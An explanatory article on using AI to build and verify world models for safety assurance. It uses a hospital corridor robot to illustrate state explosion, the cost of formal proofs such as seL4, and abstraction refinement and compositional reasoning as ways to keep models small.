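# Using AI to build and check world models for safety assurance: model complexity and remaining uncertainty

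## What is a world model in a safety argument?

In safety engineering, a world model describes how a system's surroundings change, including in response to the system's actions. It may be a set of equations, a computer program or a trained neural network. Some arguments for the safety of an AI system depend on such a model, so their conclusion is conditional: if the model is right, the system will stay within stated limits. Engineers have long reasoned this way about aircraft controllers. In the 2020s, some AI researchers proposed extending the method to much more general systems, with AI doing much of the work of writing and checking the models.

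CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* describes Moxi, a delivery robot that carries linen, medication and lab samples and calls elevators by itself. Its maker says 25 American hospitals use it. The example here is a simpler, imaginary robot that drives along one hospital corridor between a pharmacy and a ward. A laser scanner measures the distance to whatever is nearby, and the robot's software picks a speed ten times a second. Doors open onto the corridor, people walk there, and the robot must not hit anyone.

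"Must not hit anyone" is still too loose to prove. A safety specification states precisely, in the model's terms, which outcomes are acceptable, so writing one requires deciding what counts as safe. No controller can prevent a person from walking into a stationary robot. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore defines "passive safety", which requires the robot's distance to every obstacle to be greater than zero whenever the robot is moving. This still permits the robot to stop abruptly in front of a porter pushing a bed. A stricter version, "passive friendly safety", also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop, and proving it requires assumptions about how quickly they react and brake.

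A verifier is a procedure that establishes whether the system meets its specification according to the model, or how likely it is to do so. Mitsch and colleagues used a theorem prover, a program that builds a mathematical proof covering every possible run of the model, even if there are infinitely many. Simulating a million journeys would be a weaker method because it would cover only those journeys.

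The proof then becomes part of an assurance case (also called a safety case), a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the engineering tradition behind assurance cases, in which the people who build and evaluate a critical system must understand almost completely how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Besides the proof, the robot's case would include brake tests on the hospital's own floors, a record of how fast people move there, and reasons to believe that the scanner detects a small child as reliably as an adult.

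### Outputs and outcomes

Some safety claims don't need a world model. For example, an engineer can verify that the software never commands more than 1.2 metres per second by analysing the software alone, checking that no scanner reading leads to a higher number. The claim then holds in any environment. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) call this a specification over inputs and outputs, and point out that it is the only kind anyone can verify without a world model. But people usually care about the relation between inputs and outcomes, such as whether somebody gets hurt.

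The proof by Mitsch and colleagues makes the difference concrete. In their basic model of passive safety, a robot moving at speed $v$ may accelerate only if its gap to the nearest person (the larger of the distances along and across the corridor) exceeds

$$\frac{v+u}{2}\,\varepsilon \;+\; \frac{u^2}{2b} \;+\; V\left(\varepsilon + \frac{u}{b}\right), \qquad u = v + A\varepsilon$$

Here $b$ is the robot's braking power, $A$ is its greatest acceleration, $\varepsilon$ is the longest time between two decisions, and $V$ is the top speed of the people around it. The speed $u$ is what the robot reaches if it accelerates for one full interval before braking. The first term is the distance the robot covers during that interval, the second is its braking distance from speed $u$, and the last is the distance a person can cover towards the robot in the meantime.

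As a plausible example, a robot travels at 1 metre per second, can speed up or slow down by 1 metre per second each second, and makes a decision every tenth of a second. If people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second, the required gap is about 2.5 metres. If a nurse runs to an emergency at 3 metres per second, the required gap is about 4.3 metres, and a robot that relies on 2.5 may still be moving when they meet. The software has not changed and every speed command was within the limit, but the assumed maximum speed of people, $V$, was too low for this hospital.

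Assumptions of this kind are common in robotics. *Development of smart patient care robot with enhanced autonomous navigation* simulated a ward with no moving patients or staff, on the grounds that the robot would make its rounds at night or when few people were about, and that slow walkers could be treated as fixed obstacles. This may well be reasonable for a robot that works at night, but a safety claim that relies on it would not carry over to visiting hours.

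Bloomfield and Rushby go further, arguing that any system that interacts with the world needs a model of the relevant parts of it, at least to choose effective actions. For a simple controller, engineers use the model during design, and the finished machine contains it only indirectly, as a control law. In the distance rule above, for example, the robot applies a formula that represents the corridor and the people walking in it only through $V$. A self-driving car's perception system, by contrast, builds a model of the road while the car is driving, and a separate "guard" can test each proposed action on that model before the car carries it out. Bloomfield and Rushby add that such a guard is only as good as the model it uses.

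### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues combine a world model, a specification and a verifier into a general scheme they call guaranteed safe AI. A system qualifies if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that meets three conditions. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled by collective deliberation. The verifier must supply the guarantee relative to the world model, as a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as the computation continues. The world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate them conservatively.

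The condition on the world model is the most demanding. The model must over-approximate the real corridor, which means it must allow everything that can happen there, and possibly more. In the model of Mitsch and colleagues, people may move in any direction at any speed up to $V$ and change speed and direction at every step, even walking straight at the robot. If the robot is safe among these people, it is also safe among real ones, provided that no real person moves faster than $V$. If the model leaves out something people actually do, the proof no longer applies to the corridor, whereas adding something they never do only makes the robot stop more often than it needs to. But the model cannot allow everything, because if people could also appear suddenly in front of the robot, no moving robot could be proved safe.

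The word "relevant" keeps the requirement reasonable, since it lets the model ignore details such as the colour of the walls. What the robot is carrying is relevant because a full load of saline lengthens the braking distance, but the people building the model may not notice this at first.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give the definition in symbols. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the system chooses its actions from what it has observed and done so far. A world model is a function

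$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S))$$

which takes the current state of the world and an action (in this formula $A$ is the set of possible actions) and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. A specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, in general as a range, and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the range falls within permitted bounds. For the robot, $\psi$ could be the lowest probability, across everything the model allows, of finishing a shift without touching anyone while in motion. The hospital might insist on at least 0.999999.

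A world model uses a set of distributions instead of just one because some uncertainty is Knightian, meaning that no single probability can be justified for it. Engineers can measure how often the wheels slip on a wet floor and enter a probability, but nobody has a defensible figure for how often a visitor will turn round and step backwards without looking. One way to treat Knightian uncertainty is nondeterminism, where the model lists what may happen without assigning probabilities and the proof has to cover every item. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this for human behaviour in particular, since they doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both highly accurate and open to inspection.

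### Six levels of world model

The definition doesn't specify what the model is made of. Dalrymple and colleagues arrange the options on a scale by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. The scale for the corridor is roughly as follows.

- Level 0: there is no world model. Engineers train the robot on recordings of past journeys. If everyone in the recordings walked at an ordinary pace, the robot's behaviour depends on that, and nobody has written it down.
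- Level 1: the model is a trained black-box simulator. A neural network that has learned from corridor video generates the next few seconds for any speed command. Engineers can run the robot in it as often as they like, but they cannot read off what it takes for granted.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, that is, explicit accounts of what brings about what and how probably. People test the system by checking whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made, say a published account of how pedestrians avoid one another.
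- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the causal model or models, which may still be machine-written. A ward manager can find the line that caps walking speed at 1.5 metres per second and object to it.
- Level 4: the model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. The stopping distance follows from the mechanics of wheel, brake and floor instead of from a curve fitted to test runs.
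- Level 5: there is again no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

The cap on speed commands reaches level 5 because it is true of the software whatever the corridor contains. The claim that nobody is hit cannot reach level 5 as long as the robot moves at all, because in some possible world the floor is sheer ice. So the strongest guarantees are available for claims about outputs but not for claims about outcomes. Even level 4 depends partly on observation. Dalrymple and colleagues note that perfect physics does not supply the initial conditions. For example, nobody could work out from the laws of mechanics that a cleaner has just mopped outside room 12.

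Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-written models at level 4 or 5, which seems too high. The hand-written model by Mitsch and colleagues is explicit, but its speed limit for obstacles is an assumption that does not follow from physics, so by the wording of the scale it belongs nearer to level 3. For models that AI systems write as programs, Dalrymple and colleagues expect level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. A single safety argument can also mix levels, for example by modelling the robot's sensors rigorously and the visitors more loosely.

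### Prediction and assurance

Most people who work on "world models" in AI mean something close to level 1. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes them as internal simulators that learn the structure and dynamics of an environment, but says the field has no consensus on what a world model is. Developers build these simulators to help machines predict and plan, and some are very good at it. However, good prediction alone does not make a simulator suitable as the model in a safety argument.

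High predictive accuracy does not by itself make a world model adequate for a safety argument. Suppose a linen trolley hides a doorway from a robot, and nobody steps out on 999 of every 1,000 passes. A predictor that always forecasts an empty corridor is right 99.9 per cent of the time. If the robot passes 200 such doorways a day, the forecast fails about once every five days, each time when someone is stepping out. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example of a car turning left across traffic. The most likely future is a clear road, but the decision to accelerate should depend on the pedestrian who may be hidden behind an obstruction. Better-calibrated probabilities do not help if the model does not represent that pedestrian.

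*Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that planning can worsen the effects of a model's mistakes, because a planner searching for the best action tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. The survey also contrasts simulators built from physical equations, which can have stated conditions under which they are valid, with simulators learned from data, whose validity depends on the data and on how well they generalize.

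Researchers at the University of York argue in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) that assurance also needs models that explicitly represent assumptions, causal relationships, uncertainty and operating limits. Causal relationships are the least obvious of these requirements. A learned model of the corridor might pick up that the robot has fewer near misses when the lights are dim, which happens because the lights are dim at night, when the corridor is empty. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the lights fail at noon needs to know how darkness affects the robot's sensors and people's ability to notice the robot. Relying on the correlation would wrongly lead the engineer to expect fewer near misses.

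*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format that meets these demands. The format is a machine-checkable model that combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies to define the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. The paper illustrates it with hazard analysis for automated driving. Somebody still has to write down every assumption and every cause that bears on the claim.

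### The proposal

This is why people have proposed giving the work to AI. The British research agency ARIA has run a programme on the idea. AI systems would write most of the world model as a program that people can read, and would search for proofs about it. People would decide on the specification, audit the model and check the proofs with small, trusted software.

Each additional door, person or trolley multiplies the number of situations that such a model has to represent, and a verifier that must cover them all may never finish. More computing power does not by itself show whether the model matches the world. Mitsch and colleagues write that formal verification either finds the faults in a model or establishes that there are none, but "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic". To check this, they use monitors that compare actual motion with the model while the robot drives.

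## Why do these models grow exponentially, and why can people not keep up?

A world model can be too big in four ways. Its description, the text that defines it, may be too long. Its state space, the set of distinct situations it can represent, may be too large. A computer may need too much time or memory to analyse it, and people may need too many months to write it and compare it with the real place. These quantities can vary almost independently. For instance, the proof by Mitsch and colleagues covers infinitely many positions and speeds, yet its main condition fits on one line.

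### Counting the corridor's states

Suppose the hospital corridor is 20 metres long and a modeller divides it into 20 positions. The robot occupies one position, each person occupies one (they may share), and each door is open or shut. With $k$ people and $d$ doors, the number of states is

$$20^{k+1} \times 2^d$$

A model with two people and three doors has 64,000 states. With six people and ten doors, it has about $1.3 \times 10^{12}$, roughly 20 million times as many, because each further person multiplies the total by 20 and each further door doubles it. Engineers call this exponential growth state explosion. The model's description hardly changes, because the modeller writes one rule for how a person moves and one for how a door behaves, then changes only the number of people and doors.

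The time an analysis takes depends on the number of steps between states as well as the number of states. Suppose that at each tick of the model's clock, a person can stay put or move one position either way, and a door can end up open or shut regardless of its previous state. The robot's software determines the robot's own move. A simple verifier that checked every possible step separately, at a million steps per second, would take the following times.

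| People | Doors | States | Steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 64,000 | 4.3 million | 4 seconds |
| 4 | 6 | 205 million | $9.3 \times 10^{11}$ | 11 days |
| 6 | 10 | $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ | $8.0 \times 10^{17}$ | 25,000 years |

The last column assumes a method that looks at steps one by one, so it is not a forecast. Much better methods exist, and some could probably handle even the largest of these corridors. But a faster computer barely helps the one-by-one method. A machine a thousand times as fast would still need 25 years for the bottom row, and adding two more people would cancel the gain many times over.

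### Other sources of growth

As with people and doors, any $k$ components with $m$ states each have up to $m^k$ joint states. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, counts 1,024 states for ten flip-flops, which are circuits that store one bit each. For the 64 kilobytes of fast memory attached to one core of an ordinary processor, he counts about $2^{512{,}000}$, a number with more than 150,000 digits. The robot also has a processor, so any usable model of the robot has to leave out nearly everything about its computer.

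Continuous quantities cause similar growth. If a modeller scales $d$ of them (here $d$ counts quantities, not doors) to run from 0 to 1 and divides each into intervals of width $\delta$, the model has $(1/\delta)^d$ cells. A robot has a position along the corridor, a position across it, a heading and a speed, and each person has two coordinates of position and two of velocity, so a robot and two people have 12 quantities. With $\delta = 0.01$ there are $10^{24}$ cells, and halving $\delta$ multiplies that number by 4,096.

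Dalrymple and colleagues note that a more abstract state space, such as one with larger cells, may make verification more tractable but predictions less accurate. In the corridor, the loss of accuracy can be large. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 centimetres between two of the robot's decisions, which may be just enough to cross from one 1-metre cell into the next. The model doesn't record where within the cell the person stands, so to remain an over-approximation it has to allow another crossing a tenth of a second later, and then another. People in this model can therefore move at 10 metres per second. At that speed, the distance rule of Mitsch and colleagues requires a gap of almost 13 metres in a 20-metre corridor, so the robot would be safe but would hardly ever move.

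With 10-centimetre positions, the top speed in the model falls to 2 metres per second and the required gap to about 3.1 metres. With 1-centimetre positions, the top speed is the intended 1.5 metres per second and the gap is back to 2.5 metres. However, for six people and a robot, each refinement multiplies the number of states by ten million, so the finest version has about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ states. A modeller could correct the speed in other ways, such as recording how long ago each person last changed position, but that adds a variable for every person, which also increases the number of states.

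Concurrency, where several things happen at once in no fixed order, adds to the number of possible histories. If the robot's scanner, route planner and wheel controller run as separate programs, each takes ten steps, and nothing fixes whose step comes next, the steps can interleave in about 5.55 trillion orders. A fault may show up in only one of them. This is a much bigger problem for testing than for exhaustive verification, because many orders pass through the same intermediate situations, which a verifier can check once each. There are only $11^3 = 1{,}331$ combinations of how far each program has got. But each combination can occur with many different memory contents, and real systems have far more than thirty steps. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, on a model in which eight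 processor cores, a disk controller and sudden power failures interleave at the level of individual memory reads and writes.

The number of cases to check can also grow exponentially when the robot cannot see everything. If a linen trolley hides part of the corridor, a controller that reasons about who may be behind it must track a set of possibilities. One unseen person with 20 possible positions gives about a million such sets ($2^{20} - 1$). Two unseen people have 400 joint positions, which give about $10^{120}$ sets. If the controller also assigns probabilities to the possibilities, its beliefs form a continuum, so a verifier cannot list them. A verifier can avoid this problem by checking only a controller that reacts to the latest scanner reading and remembers nothing, but a robot with such a controller would forget a child who had just stepped behind the trolley.

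### What complexity theory proves

Model checking is the automated verification that a formal model has a stated property, such as "the robot is never moving while it touches somebody". For a widely used language of properties over time, a known method takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by $2^{|\varphi|}$, where $|\varphi|$ is the length of the property. Properties are usually short and state spaces huge, so in practice the problem is the size of the state space. *A Parametric Analysis of the State Explosion Problem in Model Checking* (Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen, 2002) studies the case where the input is a list of components instead of a list of states. The length of the input is then roughly the sum of the component sizes, while the size of the state space is their product. In the large corridor, seven movers with 20 positions each and ten doors with two states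 each give a sum of 160 and a product of $1.3 \times 10^{12}$.

For such compact descriptions, even deciding whether the system can get from one given state to another is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the input's length, and a "complete" problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Most researchers believe that no algorithm can solve PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time. Model checking of these descriptions is EXPTIME-complete for properties written in a richer language called the modal µ-calculus, and its worst-case running time has been proven to grow faster than any polynomial.

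A collection of small components can imitate a computer. Demri and colleagues use one component for each cell of the computer's memory, one for the state of its program and one for the position where it reads and writes. The components move together, and they can reach a certain joint state exactly when the program accepts its input. So a shortcut that worked for every question about reachable states would also give the outcome of every computation that fits in that much memory.

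With $k$ components and an input of size $n$, exhaustive search takes time of the order of $n^k$, which is polynomial for any fixed $k$, but the exponent rises with the number of components. A better algorithm would take time $f(k) \times n^c$, where $f(k)$ depends only on the number of components and the exponent $c$ stays the same however many there are. In the corridor, a tenfold finer grid would then multiply the work by perhaps a hundred (if $c$ were 2) instead of ten million. Demri and colleagues show that such an algorithm very probably does not exist for any of the problems they study, even when they change how the components synchronize or remove all choice from each component's behaviour.

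Adding probabilities does not make the problem easier. A probabilistic network lists variables, shows which ones directly influence which, and states how likely each variable's values are, given those influences. Such a network can represent any logical formula over 30 yes-or-no variables by setting each variable with a fair coin flip and adding further variables that compute whether the formula is true. The probability that the formula is true is then the number of settings that satisfy it, divided by $2^{30}$. A method that quickly computed exact probabilities in every network could therefore quickly count the solutions of every formula. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, and researchers generally believe that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution.

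But these results all concern the worst possible input. If each of the 30 variables depends only on the one before it (a wet floor makes a slip more likely, a slip makes a long stop more likely, and so on), a program can work along the chain in about 30 small calculations instead of checking a billion combinations. The hospital corridor, unlike the models used in the proofs, also wasn't designed to imitate a computer. Clarke's lecture *Model Checking and the Curse of Dimensionality* describes state explosion as unavoidable in the worst case, but reports that better data structures and search algorithms now let verifiers handle systems with "astronomical numbers of states". Other ways to exploit a model's structure include abstraction, which merges situations whose differences don't matter for the specification, and compositional reasoning, which proves facts about parts separately. The theorems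 rule out a method that is guaranteed to work on every model, but a method may still work on a particular model, and usually the only way to find out is to try it.

### The cost of proofs by hand

When there are too many states to list, engineers can turn to a general proof like that of Mitsch and colleagues. The central step is usually to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step keeps true. For the robot, it might be that whenever the robot is moving, the gap to the nearest person exceeds the distance that the two could cover before the robot stops. With the right invariant, engineers don't have to list the states, but finding it is hard, and for decades it was a job for specialists.

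The best-documented case is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware for all other programs. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires. According to *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C. It ran to 200,000 lines, all written by hand and checked by machine. By 2015, new features and further proofs had brought the proof files to about 500,000 lines.

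The developers reported that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took about 20. A second proof would take less effort, since nine of the 20 went into tools and libraries, and they expected a similar kernel to need about six. In the largest stage of the proof, 80 per cent of the effort went into invariants, of which the project proved more than 150.

These invariants also made some changes laborious, and the number of lines changed was a poor guide to the work involved. When the developers added a simple system call that bundled a few existing ones, the programming took a day and repairing the proof took less than a week. A faster way of replying to messages altered less than 5 per cent of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

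Dividing 200,000 lines of proof by 7,500 lines of code gives about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) explains that this ratio should not be used to estimate the cost of verifying larger systems, because a ratio is a fair basis for comparison only if the two quantities grow in proportion, and these do not. The evidence comes from *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification* (Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, 2015), which found that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement proved. The sample was 15,018 lemmas (intermediate results used to build larger proofs) from seL4 and a public archive, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) found across nine projects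 connected with seL4 that human effort rises in proportion to the length of the proof.

Together, the two findings suggest that a statement twice as long takes about four times as much work to prove. This is an extrapolation from single lemmas, and a team that can split a large claim into many small, separate ones should do better. Such growth is also far slower than exponential. A specification ten times as long would take a hundred times the effort, whereas adding ten people to the corridor would multiply the number of states by $10^{13}$. Human effort still became the bottleneck, because a hundred times 11 person-years is more than any organisation will put into a proof. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 statement of the aims of ARIA's programme, says that "proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size".

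seL4 was in one respect an easy case, because its environment was mainly a processor with a manual, and the developers could assume that the processor and the compiler worked as documented. No comparable documentation exists for an environment such as a hospital corridor. Dalrymple and colleagues consider hand-written models feasible where engineers know or control the operating environment, and think such models give the best understanding of what is assumed and where the model applies. They doubt that people could write a sufficiently accurate model entirely by hand for systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem.

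The modeller's work grows with the number of different kinds of thing in the model, not the number of states. Going from two visitors to six adds states but requires no new writing. When a new kind of thing is added, somebody has to ask how it interacts with every other kind. For example, a child can run ahead of a parent, a porter and a bed move as one long object, and a cleaning machine both blocks the corridor and wets the floor. Ten kinds of thing make 45 pairs of different kinds to consider, even before groups of three. Most pairs will turn out not to matter, but somebody who knows the ward has to decide which ones do.

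### Software that outruns its checkers

The figures for seL4 are now out of date. According to *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to F*, a language for writing verified software, AI agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025. A system described in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) proves up to 77.6 per cent of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich went from an idea to a finished proof about the whole xv6 kernel, 6,657 lines of code, in 102 days. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof. The proof is eight times as long as the original seL4 proof, for a slightly smaller kernel, but it goes down to a much more detailed model of the hardware.

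The two researchers still had to lay out the plan, were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications, and typed instructions to the agents that were about three times as long as their paper. They also found a bug in the published processor model that the proof relies on. This model is the kernel's world model and came from the organisation that maintains the processor standard, so even a carefully written model of a fully documented machine contained an error.

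Cheaper proofs need not close the gap, because AI has made software cheaper too. Ammann writes that agents can now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that the ability to verify it has not kept pace. In one example, an AI model rebuilt a 16,000-line biology toolkit on its own, which would have taken an engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's old rate of 11 person-years for 7,500 lines, proving that toolkit correct would have taken more than 20 person-years, even if effort grew only in proportion to code length. AI shortens that work as well, but the proof is still the expensive part. In *Are we formal proofs yet?*, Spiwack (2026) had an agent write both the code and the proofs for a small program that decides whether a logical formula has a solution, and roughly guesses that the proofs cost a hundred times as much to generate as the code.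 If that ratio is typical, an organisation that spends its whole AI budget on new features will produce far more code than it can afford to prove correct.

Writing the specification was the other obstacle in this experiment. The program's purpose was simple to state, but the main invariant took about 50 lines, and Spiwack, who has a doctorate in the field, at first left out necessary parts. The agent then spent a long time trying to prove something unprovable before the next attempt could begin. Spiwack judged the whole process much faster than writing a program and its proof by hand, but slower than writing the program alone. This was one person's small project, and a better model might do better, but it suggests that writing specifications is hard to automate. As machines take over proof search, Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on the specifications and the assumptions around them,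 which people will have to audit carefully.

Every new release of the robot's software can create this kind of work for the hospital. If a new route planner sends the robot closer to doorways, the model has to include how fast the doors open, which the old model could safely leave out. An AI system might write the planner and prove it safe relative to the model overnight, but somebody still has to notice that door speed now matters and go to the ward to measure it. Other measurements take longer. For example, the only way to learn how fast nurses run in an emergency is to wait for emergencies.

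## How can a model be kept small enough to analyse?

Whether the robot can hit someone in the next second depends on how close the nearest person is. The other five people in the large corridor can stand anywhere, so most of the model's $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ states differ in ways that do not affect whether a collision happens. Engineers use this to shrink the model in four main ways: they merge states, check parts separately, list what people may do without predicting it, and record which variables influence which. Each method has a drawback, usually a more cautious robot or more work for the modeller.

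### Merging states

Suppose a small model of the corridor records only the robot's speed (0, 0.5 or 1 metre per second) and the distance to the nearest person, in four bands. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 states, however many people there are. Each step of the model covers one second. At the start of each step, the software uses the distance band to choose the speed the robot will reach by the end of that step.

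| Distance to the nearest person | Speeds the software may pick |
|---|---|
| over 7.5 m | 0, 0.5 or 1 m/s |
| 5 to 7.5 m | 0 or 0.5 m/s |
| 2.5 to 5 m | 0 |
| under 2.5 m | 0 |

In one second, the robot and a person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second close the gap by at most 2.5 metres, so a person can come at most one band nearer per step. Anyone in the nearest band at the end of a step was therefore in one of the two nearest bands at its start, where the software triggers a stop. This means the robot is never moving at the start of a second if someone is less than 2.5 metres away, and nobody further away can reach it within that second. This proves passive safety for the small model, as long as nobody can enter the corridor from a room.

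The proof is only useful if it also holds for the detailed model with all its positions. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, give a condition for this. Let $h$ be the function that assigns each detailed state $a$ to the small state it belongs to. The small model must then contain a step wherever the detailed model has one:

$$a \to b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(a) \to h(b)$$

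The small model must also include the image of every starting state of the detailed model, and it must count a small state as unsafe if any of the detailed states merged into it is unsafe. An abstraction that meets these conditions is sound, so the small model over-approximates the detailed one.

The proof carries over to the detailed model because, by the condition, $h$ maps every detailed run $a_0 \to a_1 \to a_2 \to \cdots$ to a run $h(a_0) \to h(a_1) \to h(a_2) \to \cdots$ of the small model. If the detailed run ended in a collision, its image would end in an unsafe small state, which the proof rules out. The small model may have many other runs that match nothing in the detailed one, but these don't invalidate the proof.

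The argument works for claims about every run, but not for claims that something is possible, such as "the robot can get from the pharmacy to the ward", because the small model may contain a route that the detailed one lacks. A verifier may also be unable to prove a true claim using an abstraction. In an example from Clarke and colleagues, an engineer merges a traffic light's green and yellow states into a single state, "go". The real light always returns to red, but the merged model can stay in "go" forever, so a verifier cannot prove that the light will turn red.

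For models with probabilities, Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition as

$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g$$

Here $f$ is one step of the detailed dynamics, $g$ is one step of the abstract dynamics, and $a$ is now the relation that translates detailed states into abstract ones. Read from left to right, the formula requires every outcome of taking a detailed step and then translating to be a possible outcome of translating first and then taking an abstract step.

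The drawback of the 12-state model is that the robot stops for anyone within 5 metres, whereas the distance rule of Mitsch and colleagues required about 2.5 metres. The small model is also sound only relative to the detailed model. If the detailed model caps walking speed at 1.5 metres per second, the small model has the same cap, and a running nurse would exceed the limit in both.

### Removing false alarms

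Real corridors have doors. Suppose these are powered, take two seconds to open, and signal the robot as soon as they start opening. The robot needs about one second to brake from full speed, and its software stops it whenever a door is opening or open. So in the detailed model, the robot is always stationary by the time anyone can come through a door.

The 12-state model has no doors, so it needs looser rules to remain an over-approximation. Somebody may appear at any distance and at any moment, because a door is open in some states of the detailed model. The robot may stop for no visible reason, but doesn't have to. A verifier that checks the 12 states soon reports a collision course in which the robot is travelling at 1 metre per second with nobody within 7.5 metres, and a second later it is still moving with somebody beside it.

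A run like this, which shows how a model violates its specification, is called a counterexample. This one is "spurious", meaning a false alarm, because it has the person coming through a closed door. Replaying it in the detailed model shows that somebody could appear there only if a door had been open, in which case the robot would have been stationary.

Adding one variable, which records whether any door is open, solves the problem and doubles the model to 24 states. People can then appear only when a door is open, and the robot must be stationary whenever one is. The robot can reach 13 of the 24 states, and it is not moving in any of those where somebody is under 2.5 metres away. The single variable stands for all ten doors, which had 1,024 combinations in the detailed model. However, the robot now waits whenever anybody opens any door in the corridor, which could be most of the afternoon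 at visiting time. If that is unacceptable, the modeller can record how far away the open door is, which adds more states.

Clarke and colleagues turned this procedure into an automatic loop, known as counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR):

1. Build a coarse abstraction from the conditions in the program, merging values that no condition tells apart. For two variables that each take the values 0, 1 and 2, and a program that only ever asks whether $x = y$, $x < y$ or $y = 2$, the nine combinations shrink to five classes.
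2. Check the abstraction. If it satisfies the specification, so does the detailed model, and the loop ends. Otherwise, replay the counterexample in the detailed model. If it works there too, it is a real fault, and the loop also ends.
3. If the counterexample is spurious, find the point at which no detailed run can follow it any further, split the merged state responsible, and go back to step 2.

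The door variable split all 12 states at once. Clarke and colleagues split only one class per round, which keeps the model smaller but may take more rounds. They proved that finding the coarsest split that removes a given false alarm is NP-hard, so their program computes a reasonably good split instead. After three refinements, the program found a subtle error in a Fujitsu circuit design with about 500 latches (one-bit memory elements). Two existing tools had been unable to finish analysing the design.

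Each round of refinement removes one false alarm but may leave others. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a refinement step that eliminates every abstract path of a given length to an error, though paths of other lengths may remain until a later round. The loop must end for a finite model, but in a bad case it keeps splitting abstract states until it has rebuilt the detailed model. For an infinite model, it may never end. Probabilities complicate the loop because many runs that are each unlikely can together push the chance of failure above its bound. *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) extends the method to models that mix choices with chance. It therefore defines a counterexample as a small probabilistic model together with a relation that matches it to the abstraction.

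In 2000, Clarke and colleagues described abstraction as "typically a manual process, often requiring considerable creativity". Language models can now do some of the creative part. *NeuroAbs* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies them to processor designs. To check that a processor carries out its addition instruction correctly, a verifier can ignore the circuitry for subtraction and let its output take any value. Older automatic methods tend to miss this simplification because the subtraction circuitry is physically connected to the result and is irrelevant only to this particular check. In NeuroAbs, one language model picks out the signals that matter for the property, and another rewrites selected statements of the design. A solver then tests whether each rewritten statement still allows everything the original did, and discards it if not, so a bad suggestion wastes time but cannot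 produce a false proof, provided that the solver works correctly. If the result is too coarse, it goes through the refinement loop. Yan and colleagues report faster proofs and faster bug-finding on several hardware tasks.

### Checking parts separately

The hospital's robot and its doors probably come from different manufacturers, and neither needs to know how the other's product works inside. Compositional reasoning uses such boundaries. Its basic form is the assume-guarantee rule: if part 1 has property $P$ whenever an assumption $A$ holds, and part 2 ensures $A$, then the two together have $P$. In the usual notation, with the assumption on the left of each part and the guarantee on the right,

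$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\, M_1\, \langle P\rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_2\, \langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P\rangle}$$

For the corridor, $M_1$ is the robot, $M_2$ is the set of doors, and $A$ is the assumption that nobody can pass through a door until two seconds after its signal. The robot's engineers assume $A$ and prove that the robot never hits anyone. The door engineers prove $A$ from the doors' motors and electronics, and they don't need any information about the robot to do so.

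Checking components separately can greatly reduce the number of states a verifier must visit. Ten components with 100 states each have up to $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ joint states, which would take about 3 million years to check at a million states per second. If 10 states are enough to summarise everything the other nine components may do to any one component, each check covers 100 × 10 = 1,000 states. All ten checks then cover 10,000 states, which takes a hundredth of a second at the same rate.

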